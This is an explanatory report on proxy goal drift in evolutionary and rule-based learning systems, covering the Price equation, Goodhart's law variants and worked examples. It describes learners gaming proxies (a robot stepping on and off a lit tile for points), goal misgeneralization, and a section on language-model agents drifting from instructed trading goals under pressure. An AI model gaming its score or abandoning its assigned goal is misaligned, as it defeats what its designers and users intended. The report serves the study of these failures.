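# Proxy goal drift in evolutionary and rule-based learning systems

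## Evolutionary and rule-based learners, and what it means for them to drift

Proxy goal drift happens when a learning system's behaviour moves further and further from what its designer wants, because the system keeps whatever scores well on a measure that only stands in for the designer's goal. It can occur in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying the high scorers and altering the copies, and in learning classifier systems, which breed a collection of if-then rules in much the same way. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) reports that the computer scientist John Holland published the genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, in 1975 and the first outline of a classifier system a year later. Research on these systems continues, and *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*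 (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) selected 63 papers from a period of less than two years.

Systems of this kind usually have a score that determines what they keep or discard, but no description of what the designer wants.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly scores each member, copies the better ones, and varies the copies. In *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019) used a small example in which a simulated robot must find its way from a start cell to a goal cell in a maze of 100 by 100 cells. Each candidate solution is a list of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers weight eight sensor readings, four for the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction and four for the direction of the goal. The weighted sums determine whether the robot steps left or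 right and up or down.

The program begins with random lists. It runs each robot for 300 steps and then computes its fitness, the score used to select which individuals get copied. Fitness is 1 divided by the distance between the robot's final cell and the goal. To choose a parent, the program draws five individuals at random and takes the fittest. Crossover cuts two parent lists at the same random point and swaps the tails. With probability 0.4, mutation replaces one number in a list with a new random value. The two fittest individuals pass unchanged into the next generation, which is then scored in the same way.

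What the designer wants can affect which lists survive only through fitness, and in this maze fitness fails to reflect it. The evolved robots ended up close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, with a long way still to travel. To get around the wall, the search would have had to pass through controllers with lower fitness than the ones it already had, and a procedure that copies the fittest tends to discard those. Sipper and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing the objective (reaching the goal) with the objective function (distance to the goal).

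The same loop now runs on much larger objects. In *GoalEvolve* (2026), the individuals are variants of the source code of chip-layout software, and the score combines how far a variant falls from each of the selected numerical targets. The score is zero exactly when the variant meets every target, but the variant counts as compliant only if it also passes separate validity checks.

### The parts of a learning classifier system

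A learning classifier system stores its behaviour as rules, each with a condition and an action. In the classic form, the input is a string of bits, and a condition is a string of the same length made up of the symbols 0, 1 and #. The # is a wildcard that matches either bit, so the condition 1#1 matches 111 and 101. A condition with *k* wildcards matches 2^*k* different inputs.

An imaginary cleaning robot has three sensor bits, which record whether a lamp is visible ahead, whether the charger is within reach, and whether an obstacle blocks the way. The rule "if 1## then drive forward" fires on the four of eight possible inputs in which the robot sees the lamp. It ignores the charger and obstacle bits.

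Bull describes how Holland's standard architecture of 1980 handles each step. The system compares the input with every rule's condition and puts the rules that fit in a match set. These rules often recommend different actions, so the system chooses among them by a kind of auction. Each rule in the match set makes a bid, which rises with its strength (a running estimate of the reward that follows when it acts) and with the share of its condition that is not wildcards. The system picks the winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, then carries out that rule's action. Reward from the environment raises the strength of the rule that acted. Because reward often arrives only at the end of a long sequence, each winning rule also passes its bid back to the rules that acted just before it, a scheme Holland named the bucket brigade.

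A genetic algorithm periodically breeds new rules. It picks two parents, favoring those with high strength, crosses and mutates them, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. Suppose it crosses 1## with #01 and cuts after the first symbol. The children are 101, which fires on a single input, and ###, which fires on all eight. A rule like ### is nearly always overgeneral, meaning that its action is right in some situations where it applies and wrong in others. Whether such a rule survives depends on how the system turns reward into fitness. Holland's version used strength to choose both actions and parents. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, now the best-known classifier system, which bases a rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts its reward, regardless of the reward's size.

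### Selecting whole learners or single rules

In the maze experiment the individual is a complete robot controller, whereas in Holland's classifier system it is a single rule and the learner is the entire population. Michigan-style rule learners work like Holland's system, while Pittsburgh-style systems evolve complete rule sets that compete with each other.

Schönberner and colleagues give a formula that covers both designs. A model with *K* rules answers an input *x* with

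$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m(\psi_k;x)\,\gamma_k\,\hat f_k(\theta_k;x)$$

Here *m* is 1 if rule *k* matches the input and 0 otherwise, γ is the rule's weight in the final answer, and the last factor is the rule's own answer. A Pittsburgh-style system scores the whole sum, while a Michigan-style system scores each term separately. HEROS, one of the newer systems in the survey, does both, first breeding individual rules and then breeding rule sets from them.

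The choice between scoring whole controllers and scoring single rules matters for drift because it determines how many proxies separate what the designer wants from what gets copied. A program that scores whole controllers uses one proxy, the measured result, in place of the result the designer wanted. A program that scores single rules adds a second, because it uses a rule's strength to estimate the rule's contribution to the reward. A rule that harms the system may therefore still be copied, even when the reward accurately reflects what the designer wants.

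### Intended goal, proxy and learned goal

People use "the goal" to mean three different things that need separate names. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to bring about, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity the program uses in place of the intended goal to score learners or rules. The *learned goal* is what the resulting learner pursues, which may match neither.

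The learned goal is the hardest of these to define. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. By the paper's strict standard, a learner has its own objective only if it contains a search over possible outputs and an explicit criterion for ranking them. Holland's classifier systems hardly qualify. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser standard, under which a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing a task well, regardless of its internal workings. The looser standard is the workable one for rule sets and simple controllers. The strict standard becomes relevant where evolution builds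 an internal reward system that then trains the learner during its life.

The standard illustration of the gap between a proxy and a learned goal comes from biology. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that natural selection favours genetic fitness, but people mostly care about things like food and love. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* adds that evolution gave humans an assortment of motivations, rather than the single explicit aim of having surviving offspring. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

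Other authors use different terms for the same ideas, and one of these terms can mislead. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward that the agent trains on, which this report calls the proxy. They assume in their experiments that this reward is what the designer wants, so they don't need to distinguish the two.

| Term used here | Hubinger and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues |
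|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Intended goal of the programmers | Ideal objective | No separate term |
| Proxy | Base objective | Design objective | Intended objective |
| Learned goal | Mesa-objective (found inside the system) or behavioral objective (inferred from what it does) | Revealed objective | Behavioral objective |

### A proxy goal state

Often the proxy counts visits to a *proxy goal state*, a state of the environment that earns credit because it usually accompanies the intended goal. For example, the cleaning robot's designer might want it to keep its battery full. The robot cannot reliably report its charge, but in nearly every room a lamp lights the floor tile in front of the charger, so the designer gives one point for each arrival on the lit tile. "Battery full" is the intended goal, the number of arrivals is the proxy, and "robot on the lit tile" is the proxy goal state.

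At first the arrangement works. Random controllers bump into walls and score nothing, while a controller that heads for the lamp scores a point and, if it keeps going, reaches the charger. Mutation may then produce a controller that repeatedly steps on and off the tile. In a trial of 300 steps it can collect 150 points, while a robot that stays to charge collects perhaps two. The program copies the higher-scoring controller, and after some generations the population scores highly but the robots' batteries are flat.

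The lit tile is a proxy goal state because it earns points directly. In this respect it differs from redness in a well-known example by Hubinger and colleagues, where an agent earns reward for reaching doors, all the doors in training happen to be red, and the agent may come to seek red things even though redness itself earns no reward.

### What counts as drift

*Proxy goal drift* is a growing departure of behaviour from the intended goal, over generations or learning steps, caused by selection on a proxy. A constant shortfall is therefore not drift, and neither is a sudden failure of a finished system. The causal condition suggests a thought experiment in which the same population runs again with the same mutations, but individuals are copied by lottery or by a true measure of the intended goal. If the departure persists, selection on the proxy did not cause it.

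"Proxy goal drift" is a convenient label with no single founding source. The idea has been rediscovered many times under other names, and John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compiled a long table of them, including Goodhart's law in monetary policy, Campbell's law in education, the Lucas critique in macroeconomics, the McNamara fallacy in war, and goal displacement in bureaucracies. They propose the term "proxy failure" for all of them, and the philosophical paper *Against Proxy* has adopted it. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents by a proxy. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some causes raise the proxy without raising the goal.

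John and colleagues stress that the agents may be entirely passive, since random mutation will sooner or later produce whatever raises the proxy most easily. This applies to rules in a classifier system, which have no intentions and so cannot game the proxy deliberately. However, John and colleagues' term refers to the proxy becoming a worse guide to the goal, whereas proxy goal drift refers to a change in behaviour. The two usually occur together, but the first of the hard cases below depends on the difference.

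### Drift by chance

Biologists already use "genetic drift" for random change in the make-up of a finite population that is not due to selection. The same thing happens in computer programs. If a program holds 100 individuals with equal fitness and picks the parents of each generation at random, the descendants of one individual will eventually replace all the others, and each individual has a 1 in 100 chance of being that ancestor. A useful behaviour can disappear this way even when the score has no defect.

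Repeated runs help to distinguish chance from selection on a flawed proxy. Chance moves different runs in different directions, and its effect is stronger in small populations. Selection on a flawed proxy tends to move every run toward the same kind of behaviour, and a larger population does not prevent this. In a single run the two can look identical. They can also combine, as when chance removes the last robots that still dock at the charger and selection can then choose only among robots that don't.

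### Targets that move

In another line of research the thing that drifts is the target. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability treats evolution as a restricted form of learning, and Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, asked what happens in it when the best behaviour slowly changes. The theory posits an ideal function *f* that gives the most beneficial response, +1 or −1, to every circumstance *x*. The evolving organism is another such function, *r*. Its performance is the average agreement between the two over the circumstances that it meets:

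$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r)=\mathrm{E}[f(x)\,r(x)]=1-2\,\mathrm{err}(f,r)$$

An organism that responds wrongly in 5 per cent of cases has a performance of 0.9.

Each round has a variation step and a selection step. The algorithm generates a limited number of mutants of the current function and estimates the performance of each on a sample of cases. A mutant counts as beneficial if it beats the current function by at least a set tolerance, and as neutral if its performance differs by less than that. The algorithm then picks a beneficial mutant as the next function, or a neutral one if none is beneficial. The unmutated function always counts as neutral, so there is always a candidate to pick.

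Kanade and colleagues call such an algorithm resistant to drift if it can handle a target that keeps moving at some small rate. It must reach accuracy 1 − ε with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of resources and then stay that accurate indefinitely, except with probability ε at any one time. They proved that any class of functions that can evolve toward a fixed target can also evolve toward one that moves slowly enough, and that an algorithm exists that does so without ever falling far below its starting performance. For example, when the ideal function divides its inputs by a flat boundary and the inputs have a spherically symmetric distribution, their algorithm withstands a drift rate of order ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of input dimensions. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017) later presented an algorithm that tolerates faster movement, by a factor that grows as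 1/ε², under weaker assumptions about the inputs.

None of this protects against a bad proxy, because in the theory selection measures agreement with the ideal function itself, with only sampling error. Proxy goal drift requires a gap between what is scored and what is wanted, and it can occur even when the target is fixed. The lit tile, for example, leads the robots astray in a room where nothing changes. Sipper and colleagues also distinguish their problem from dynamic fitness, in which the task changes during the run, though they note that a system with a changing task can also have a misleading score.

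### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Two terms from AI safety research are closer to drift. One is specification gaming, which Shah and colleagues describe as the result of incorrect feedback, where the behaviour that maximizes the score is not the behaviour the designer wants. The robot that steps on and off the tile is an example. Specification gaming differs from drift in being an outcome rather than a process. A program that finds an exploit in its first generation and never changes again games its specification without drifting. A population that moves toward slightly hastier docking over a thousand generations drifts, though people might not say that any single robot in it is cheating. Drift often ends in gaming, and much of the evidence about one is evidence about the other.

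In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. The learner acquires the wrong one, and the mistake shows only in new conditions. Shah and colleagues use neural networks in their main examples, but they also built one in which the learner only searches over three numbers. An assistant must learn from Alice's past bookings how she weighs a flight's cost, its stops and whether it flies at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both of her past bookings she took the only non-stop flight available, so the assistant can learn a lot about how she weighs stops but very little about how she weighs price. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive flights and night flights, reproduce her choices just as well. An assistant that settles on those weights has a perfect training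 score, but when a new list contains several non-stop flights, it books the worst of them.

Here the scoring rule, agreement with Alice's real choices, has no flaw that further selection could exploit. Training on more, and more varied, bookings would correct the assistant, whereas more generations of selection on lit tiles make the robots worse. Langosco and colleagues found the assistant's kind of failure in trained game-playing agents that headed for a coin's usual location after the coin had moved. This failure requires a change of conditions between training and use, but proxy goal drift can happen entirely during training, while the score rises.

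### Language-model agents that lose their assignment

Since 2025, "goal drift" has most often had a different meaning. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over a long task. The researchers had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, told them either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, and then gave them news and emails that encouraged them to deviate from that goal. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

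In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and transcript from this weaker model partway through, several continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal consistently across these handovers. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such lapses are hard to catch because they build up gradually from actions that each look plausible.

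The gradual slide resembles proxy goal drift, but the mechanism is different. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the task, while the text in its context changes. No process scores variants of the agent and copies the winners. Even in the handover experiment, the experimenters chose the "inherited" transcript because it showed drift, not because it scored well. The definition would apply if a company ran many agents, kept the transcripts that scored best on some metric, and started new agents from them.

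### Two hard cases

Whether a proxy that is wrong from the start produces drift depends on the initial population. In the maze, distance to the goal is a poor guide from the first generation, because it ranks a robot stuck behind the wall above one that is halfway along the correct detour. If the initial controllers are random, they do not reach the goal, and neither do the evolved ones. The score was badly chosen, but this is not drift, because the behaviour never served the intended goal. If the experimenter had instead seeded the population with hand-built controllers that could take the detour but often stopped partway, the same score could breed them out in favour of robots that press against the wall. That would be drift, even though the proxy did not get worse. This is why the definition concerns behaviour, and why a claim of drift needs a record of how well the system served the intended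 goal at some earlier time.

In the lit-tile example, selection on the proxy first improves battery charging as random wandering gives way to lamp-seeking, then undoes that improvement as lamp-seeking gives way to stepping on and off the tile. Only the second change is drift, and an observer who compared just the first and last generations might see no change in battery charge and miss it.

The other hard case is behaviour that goes astray only because the environment changed. If an electrician moves the lamp to the far end of the room, finished robots, which no longer evolve, will follow it there and run down. The departure from the intended goal is large, but it is not proxy goal drift because no selection took place while it arose. Biologists call the equivalent in organisms evolutionary mismatch. John and colleagues give the example of the human tendency to put on weight easily, which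 stored energy for uncertain times and persists where food is plentiful. If the robots are still evolving when the lamp moves, the result is proxy goal drift. Robots that stay away from the charger now score higher, so each generation will tend to charge less than the one before. A practical test is to freeze the learner. If the gap stops growing when the copying stops, selection was causing the growth.

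The test gives a less clear answer when the learner alters its environment. Shah and colleagues continually trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned reward for cutting down trees, and where trees grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, every improvement in its cutting increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long period before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. If the experimenters had frozen the agent at its peak, it would still have cut down the forest, because it already had the habit of fast cutting. But it had acquired that habit by learning from reward. Shah and colleagues classify the episode as goal misgeneralization because the agent's experience up to then was consistent with both fast and sustainable cutting. One can also describe it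 as proxy goal drift, with immediate yield as the proxy for long-run yield. On that description, the drift corrected itself, since the reward eventually fell along with the forest. The correction depended on regrowth. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and recovery was impossible.

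## Why selection on a proxy can lower the goal it stands for

In each round of copying, the average value of a quantity in a population can change because some members leave more copies than others and because some copies differ from their originals. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two effects. It holds for any quantity that has a value for every member of the population, including how well a member serves the intended goal, even if the selecting program never measures that.

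### The Price equation

Suppose that member *i* leaves *w*ᵢ copies of itself, which is its fitness, and that *z*ᵢ is its value for the quantity of interest. Let Δ*z*ᵢ be the average difference between its copies and itself. Then

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

where a bar marks an average over the population. The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness with the quantity, which is positive when members with more of it tend to leave more copies. The second term is the average change between original and copy, weighted by the number of copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

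The proof starts from the average among the copies, which is E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)] divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the average among the originals and multiplying by mean fitness leaves E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*). The first two terms are by definition the covariance of *w* and *z*.

If copying is faithful, Δ*z* is zero and only selection remains. Now let fitness equal the proxy score *p*, and let *g* be each member's contribution to the intended goal. The equation gives

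$$\Delta\bar p=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p},\qquad \Delta\bar g=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,g)}{\bar p}$$

Selection keeps raising the mean proxy as long as members differ in it, because the change depends on the proxy's variance, which is never negative. *The Price Equation Program* derives the same result as a step toward Fisher's fundamental theorem, which describes how fast selection increases fitness. The change in the mean goal depends on the covariance between the goal and the proxy, which can be negative, so the mean goal can fall while the mean proxy rises.

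The equation is an identity, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer, and that the equation defines selection in the same way. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also warns of dynamical insufficiency, which means that this generation's covariance does not determine the next one's. This is the main danger for a designer who checks a proxy once and then runs the program for a thousand generations.

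Chance can also affect the covariance, because a member may leave many copies through luck. Gardner removes this effect by replacing the actual number of copies each member left with the expected number. The remaining covariance measures selection alone, which makes the earlier distinction between genetic drift and selection on a flawed proxy exact.

### A population that improves and then gets worse

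Suppose a program copies rules in proportion to their proxy score. Honest rules score 2 on the proxy and contribute 2 to the intended goal, while idle rules score 1 and contribute 1. Gaming rules score 3 and contribute nothing. The gaming rules resemble the strong overgeneral rules of classifier systems, which receive more reward than correct rules. At the start, 30 per cent of the rules are honest, 65 per cent idle and 5 per cent gaming. There is no mutation, and the population is large enough for chance not to matter.

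The mean proxy at the start is 1.40 and the mean goal is 1.25. The average of proxy times goal is 0.30 × 4 + 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.85, so the covariance is 1.85 − 1.40 × 1.25 = 0.10. Dividing by mean fitness gives a rise in the mean goal of 0.07. Repeating the calculation for each generation gives the following table, where the last column is the change in the mean goal by the next generation.

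| Generation | Honest | Idle | Gaming | Mean proxy | Mean goal | Next change in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 1.40 | 1.25 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 46.4% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 1.32 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 52.2% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 1.91 | 1.33 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 54.5% | 14.8% | 30.7% | 2.16 | 1.24 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 50.5% | 6.8% | 42.6% | 2.36 | 1.08 | −0.19 |

Honest and gaming rules both score better than idle rules, so both replace them. Replacing an idle rule with an honest one raises the goal by 1, and replacing it with a gaming one lowers the goal by 1. The mean goal therefore changes by the growth in the honest share minus the growth in the gaming share. In the first step, the honest share grows by 12.9 percentage points and the gaming share by 5.7, so the mean goal rises. In the third step, the honest share grows by only 2.4 points and the gaming share by 11.1, so the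 mean goal falls.

The balance shifts because each generation multiplies a rule's share by its score divided by the mean score. In the first step this factor is 2.14 for gaming rules and 1.43 for honest ones, but the gaming rules are so rare that more than doubling their share adds little. As the mean score climbs toward 2, the factor for honest rules falls toward 1, and once the mean passes 2 their share shrinks too. By the tenth generation 86 per cent of the rules are gaming and the mean goal is 0.27.

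The mix of kinds changed, while the rules and the way the program scored each kind stayed the same. A designer who tested the proxy on the first generation would have found a correlation of 0.32 between proxy and goal and might have judged the proxy usable. The correlation fell to 0.02 in the second generation and −0.31 in the third.

Making the gaming rules rarer delays the decline in the mean goal but does not prevent it. If only one rule in a million is gaming at the start and nearly all of the other non-honest rules are idle, the mean goal climbs almost to 2 by the thirteenth generation, so for a dozen generations the run would look like a complete success. The mean goal then declines, slowly at first, and drops below 1 in the thirty-third generation.

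### An imperfect proxy that keeps working

Selection on a proxy can raise the goal even when the proxy is quite inaccurate. Suppose proxy and goal follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, so that the proxy accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the goal. If only the top fifth of the population by proxy survives, the survivors' average proxy is 1.40 standard deviations above the original mean, and their average goal is 0.70 standard deviations above its original mean.

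Among the survivors, however, the correlation is only about 0.26. The cut reduces the proxy's variance to 0.22 of its former value but does not reduce the variation in the goal that is unrelated to the proxy. The slope remains 0.5, so a survivor that scores one point higher on the proxy still scores half a point higher on the goal, on average. A stricter cut that keeps the top 4 per cent raises the goal's average by about 1.1 standard deviations, although the correlation falls further, to about 0.20.

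*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern benign because the goal can still improve while its correlation with the proxy falls to zero. A falling correlation among the survivors is therefore poor evidence of harm. The sign of the covariance matters much more, and in the normal case it stays positive however strict the selection.

The top scorers in the normal population are better than average by the designer's standard, though by less than their scores suggest, while those in the population of rules are useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the cases in between with a model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but the strong form when it follows a power law with a thicker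 tail than the goal's. In the strong form, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

A very high score can come from an excellent member or from an enormous error, and when errors are thick-tailed, an enormous error is by far the more common source. If the errors are unrelated to the goal, a member selected for its huge error does about as well on the goal as one picked at random. Extreme selection then loses the gains of moderate selection and leaves the population roughly where it began. The goal ends below its starting level, as it does among the rules, only if whatever produces the high score also does damage or displaces something useful.

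### Features that the proxy leaves out

When high scores displace something useful, a common reason is that the two compete for limited resources. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world has several features, all valuable, but the proxy counts only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the features from being high at once.

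In Neth's example, two nonnegative features, *x* and *y*, are subject to the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The true value is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* alone. Suppose the process starts at (3, 3), where the true value is 6. At first *x* can rise to about 3.58 without lowering *y*, which raises the true value to about 6.58. After that, *x* can rise only if *y* falls, and *y* falls by more and more for each unit gained in *x*. At the end *x* is about 4.25, *y* is zero, and the true value has fallen to about 4.25. The shared limit is enough to produce the same rise and fall without any gaming rules in the model.

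Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in general, if the process converges to the highest possible proxy value, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the process could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. This outcome does not always reduce the true value. A process that starts at (2, 2) has a true value of 4 and also ends at 4.25, so in that case selection on the proxy slightly raises the true value.

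Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to establish when maximizing a proxy causes harm, using a mathematical condition called compactness. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees harm only if some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough, and that compactness excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies fail on such scales too. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than doing nothing would.

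Actual Balance fits drift well because it refers to how good things were at the start. A population of random controllers has very little to lose compared with a population of robots that already charge reliably. But the theorem describes only the end of the process and assumes that the search reaches the highest proxy value. An evolutionary run may get stuck or stop long before that.

Neth discusses a remedy he calls chill optimization, which means stopping once the true value begins to fall and then looking for a better proxy. In the population of rules, this would mean stopping at the third generation. The remedy requires someone to notice whether the goal is rising or falling, though not to know its exact value, and the mean goal in this population changes by only 0.005 in the step before the decline begins.

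### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal *G* and instead keeps every state whose metric *M* reaches a threshold. They mention evolution as an important special case, because each generation's candidates descend from those selected in the generation before. Each mechanism affects the covariance between fitness and goal differently.

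Regressional Goodhart makes the covariance smaller than the scores suggest. If *M* equals *G* plus normal noise, selection for high *M* favours both high goal values and lucky noise, so the goal predictably falls short of the metric. The normal population above is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, but the goal still rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the noise. Such reasoning gives the team a more realistic estimate of its recruits, but if the metric is equally noisy for every player, the ranking does not change and the team drafts the same players.

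In extremal Goodhart, the covariance between proxy and goal is positive in the population where someone measured it, but selection then moves the population outside the measured range. This can lower the goal because the proxy was too simple a model of it. Suppose a robot's usefulness equals its speed minus one twentieth of its speed squared. Between speeds of 0 and 2, this is almost a straight line, so speed looks like an excellent proxy. But usefulness peaks at a speed of 10 and is back to zero at 20. The goal can also fall because of a change of regime, where the relation itself differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The three kinds of rule fit this description, because proxy and goal are equal at scores of 1 and 2 but differ at 3. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference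 between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes in the system instead of choosing among existing states. For example, a regulator may use a wind-speed model to place windmills, but many windmills slow the wind, which makes the model wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by which variable the regulator changes. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill changes a shared cause of two test scores, which makes each score less informative about the other. A regulator may also fix a variable through which the goal affects the metric, so that the metric no longer responds to the goal through that variable. Or the regulator may set the metric directly, as a teacher does by altering grades.

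*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers answers scored by a reward model, a network used in place of a better judge of quality. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. By the Price equation, this positive covariance between length and quality means that choosing the longest answers from a fixed set will favor informative ones on average. But if the process can produce new answers that are longer and no more informative, length soon stops indicating quality, because the new answers do not share the covariance found in the original set. Mutation can introduce such variants in an evolutionary program.

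Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. In one model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the metric is the regulator's goal plus another factor *X*. An agent that knows this selects in advance for states where *X* multiplied by the agent's own goal is high. Among all states, this product need not be correlated with the agent's goal. The regulator then keeps the states with a high metric, which favours high *X*. Among the preselected states, those with high *X* tend to be the ones the agent wanted, so the regulator unknowingly helps the agent. In a "cobra effect", the regulator creates the conflict by offering a reward, as in the story of colonial officials whose payments for dead cobras prompted people to farm them.

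Simple rules have no intentions, so the adversarial variant, strictly defined, could apply only to evolved learners that pursue their own goals. According to the 2022 paper on reward models, its experiments were unlikely to show this variant because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and its results might not hold for stronger models.

The four variants often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect broadly, as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. By that definition, even the harmless normal population shows a Goodhart effect. Finding that "Goodhart's law applies" to a program therefore doesn't establish whether the program is making things worse.

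### The proxy failure account and its critics

In John and colleagues' account of proxy failure, a system with a goal typically pursues it through a proxy. Selection on the proxy creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, and it will diverge unless something in the system counteracts that pressure.

For the first step, they give three reasons why a regulator cannot simply use the goal. Many goals cannot be observed directly. No regulator can foresee every consequence of what it rewards. And any procedure that must consistently choose the better of two options has to rank them, which implies a single scale. The last reason applies to an evolutionary algorithm, which has to rank candidates on a single scale before it can decide which to copy.

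The second step depends on actions that raise the proxy without raising the goal. The regulator rewards these as readily as actions that raise both, and they often take less effort. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to contain more of these shortcuts, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. Braganza's agent-based model and Eicher's simulation are a step toward such tests because they build populations with a known link between proxy and goal.

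The third step explains why proxies often survive. A peacock whose tail grows too large dies, and a company that maximizes internal targets while losing money goes bankrupt, so selection at a higher level limits failure at a lower one. In other cases the proxy merely inflates, as when school grades rise everywhere but still rank pupils correctly. Some biological signals are hard to fake because the quality they indicate directly produces them. A program that breeds single rules and then selects among whole rule sets also adds a higher level of selection, but this helps only if the score for the whole set is closer to the intended goal than the scores for the single rules.

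The third step also makes the account hard to refute, because it can attribute any divergence between a proxy and its goal to the pressure, and any lack of divergence to a constraint. The account is testable only where someone can identify the constraint in advance and say how strong it is. The Price equation specifies what to measure, the covariance of the score with the goal in each generation, but it does not identify the constraint or its strength.

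The journal published 20 commentaries on the paper, and several commentators dispute who has the goal. Nonacs argues that a peahen's true goal is to maximize the fitness of her offspring, which depends on having attractive sons, so her preference for showy tails is not a failure. Pernu similarly argues that addiction is a success from the dopamine system's perspective, and would replace talk of goals and agents with the language of control theory. Bartlett, by contrast, objects that the account relies too much on selection and neglects the ways organisms direct their own evolution. John and colleagues answer that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is uniquely correct. This concession weakens the account for organisms, because the same trait can then count as a failure or a success. It matters little for evolutionary programs, where the designer's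 intention fixes the goal, even if that goal is hard to write down.

Other commentators argue that proxies fail in more ways than the paper allowed. Kapeller and colleagues, and Watve, point to academic publishing, where the profits and prestige of journals were never well suited to advancing knowledge. In response, John and colleagues distinguish open failure, in which the proxy was poor for reasons outside the selection process, from closed failure, in which selection on the proxy made it worse. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. John and colleagues apply this distinction to Szocik's complaint that quotas for women and minorities have not ended sexism or racism. They think most of his evidence shows only that quotas are incomplete, which could be a reason to use them more widely.

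Proxy goal drift does not fit clearly on either side of this distinction. The distance score in the maze looks like an open failure, but relying on it more heavily would only speed the loss of any controllers that could already take the detour. The advice for open failures would be wrong there because it does not account for what the population could already do.

Ullman and Bridgers raise a different difficulty with the example of a tenant who is asked by the landlord to "do some weeding", pulls out three weeds, and stops. The tenant understood the request and chose to misread it, rather than being misled by a measurable proxy. John and colleagues are unsure whether such cases belong in their framework, and selection among simple rules does not produce them.

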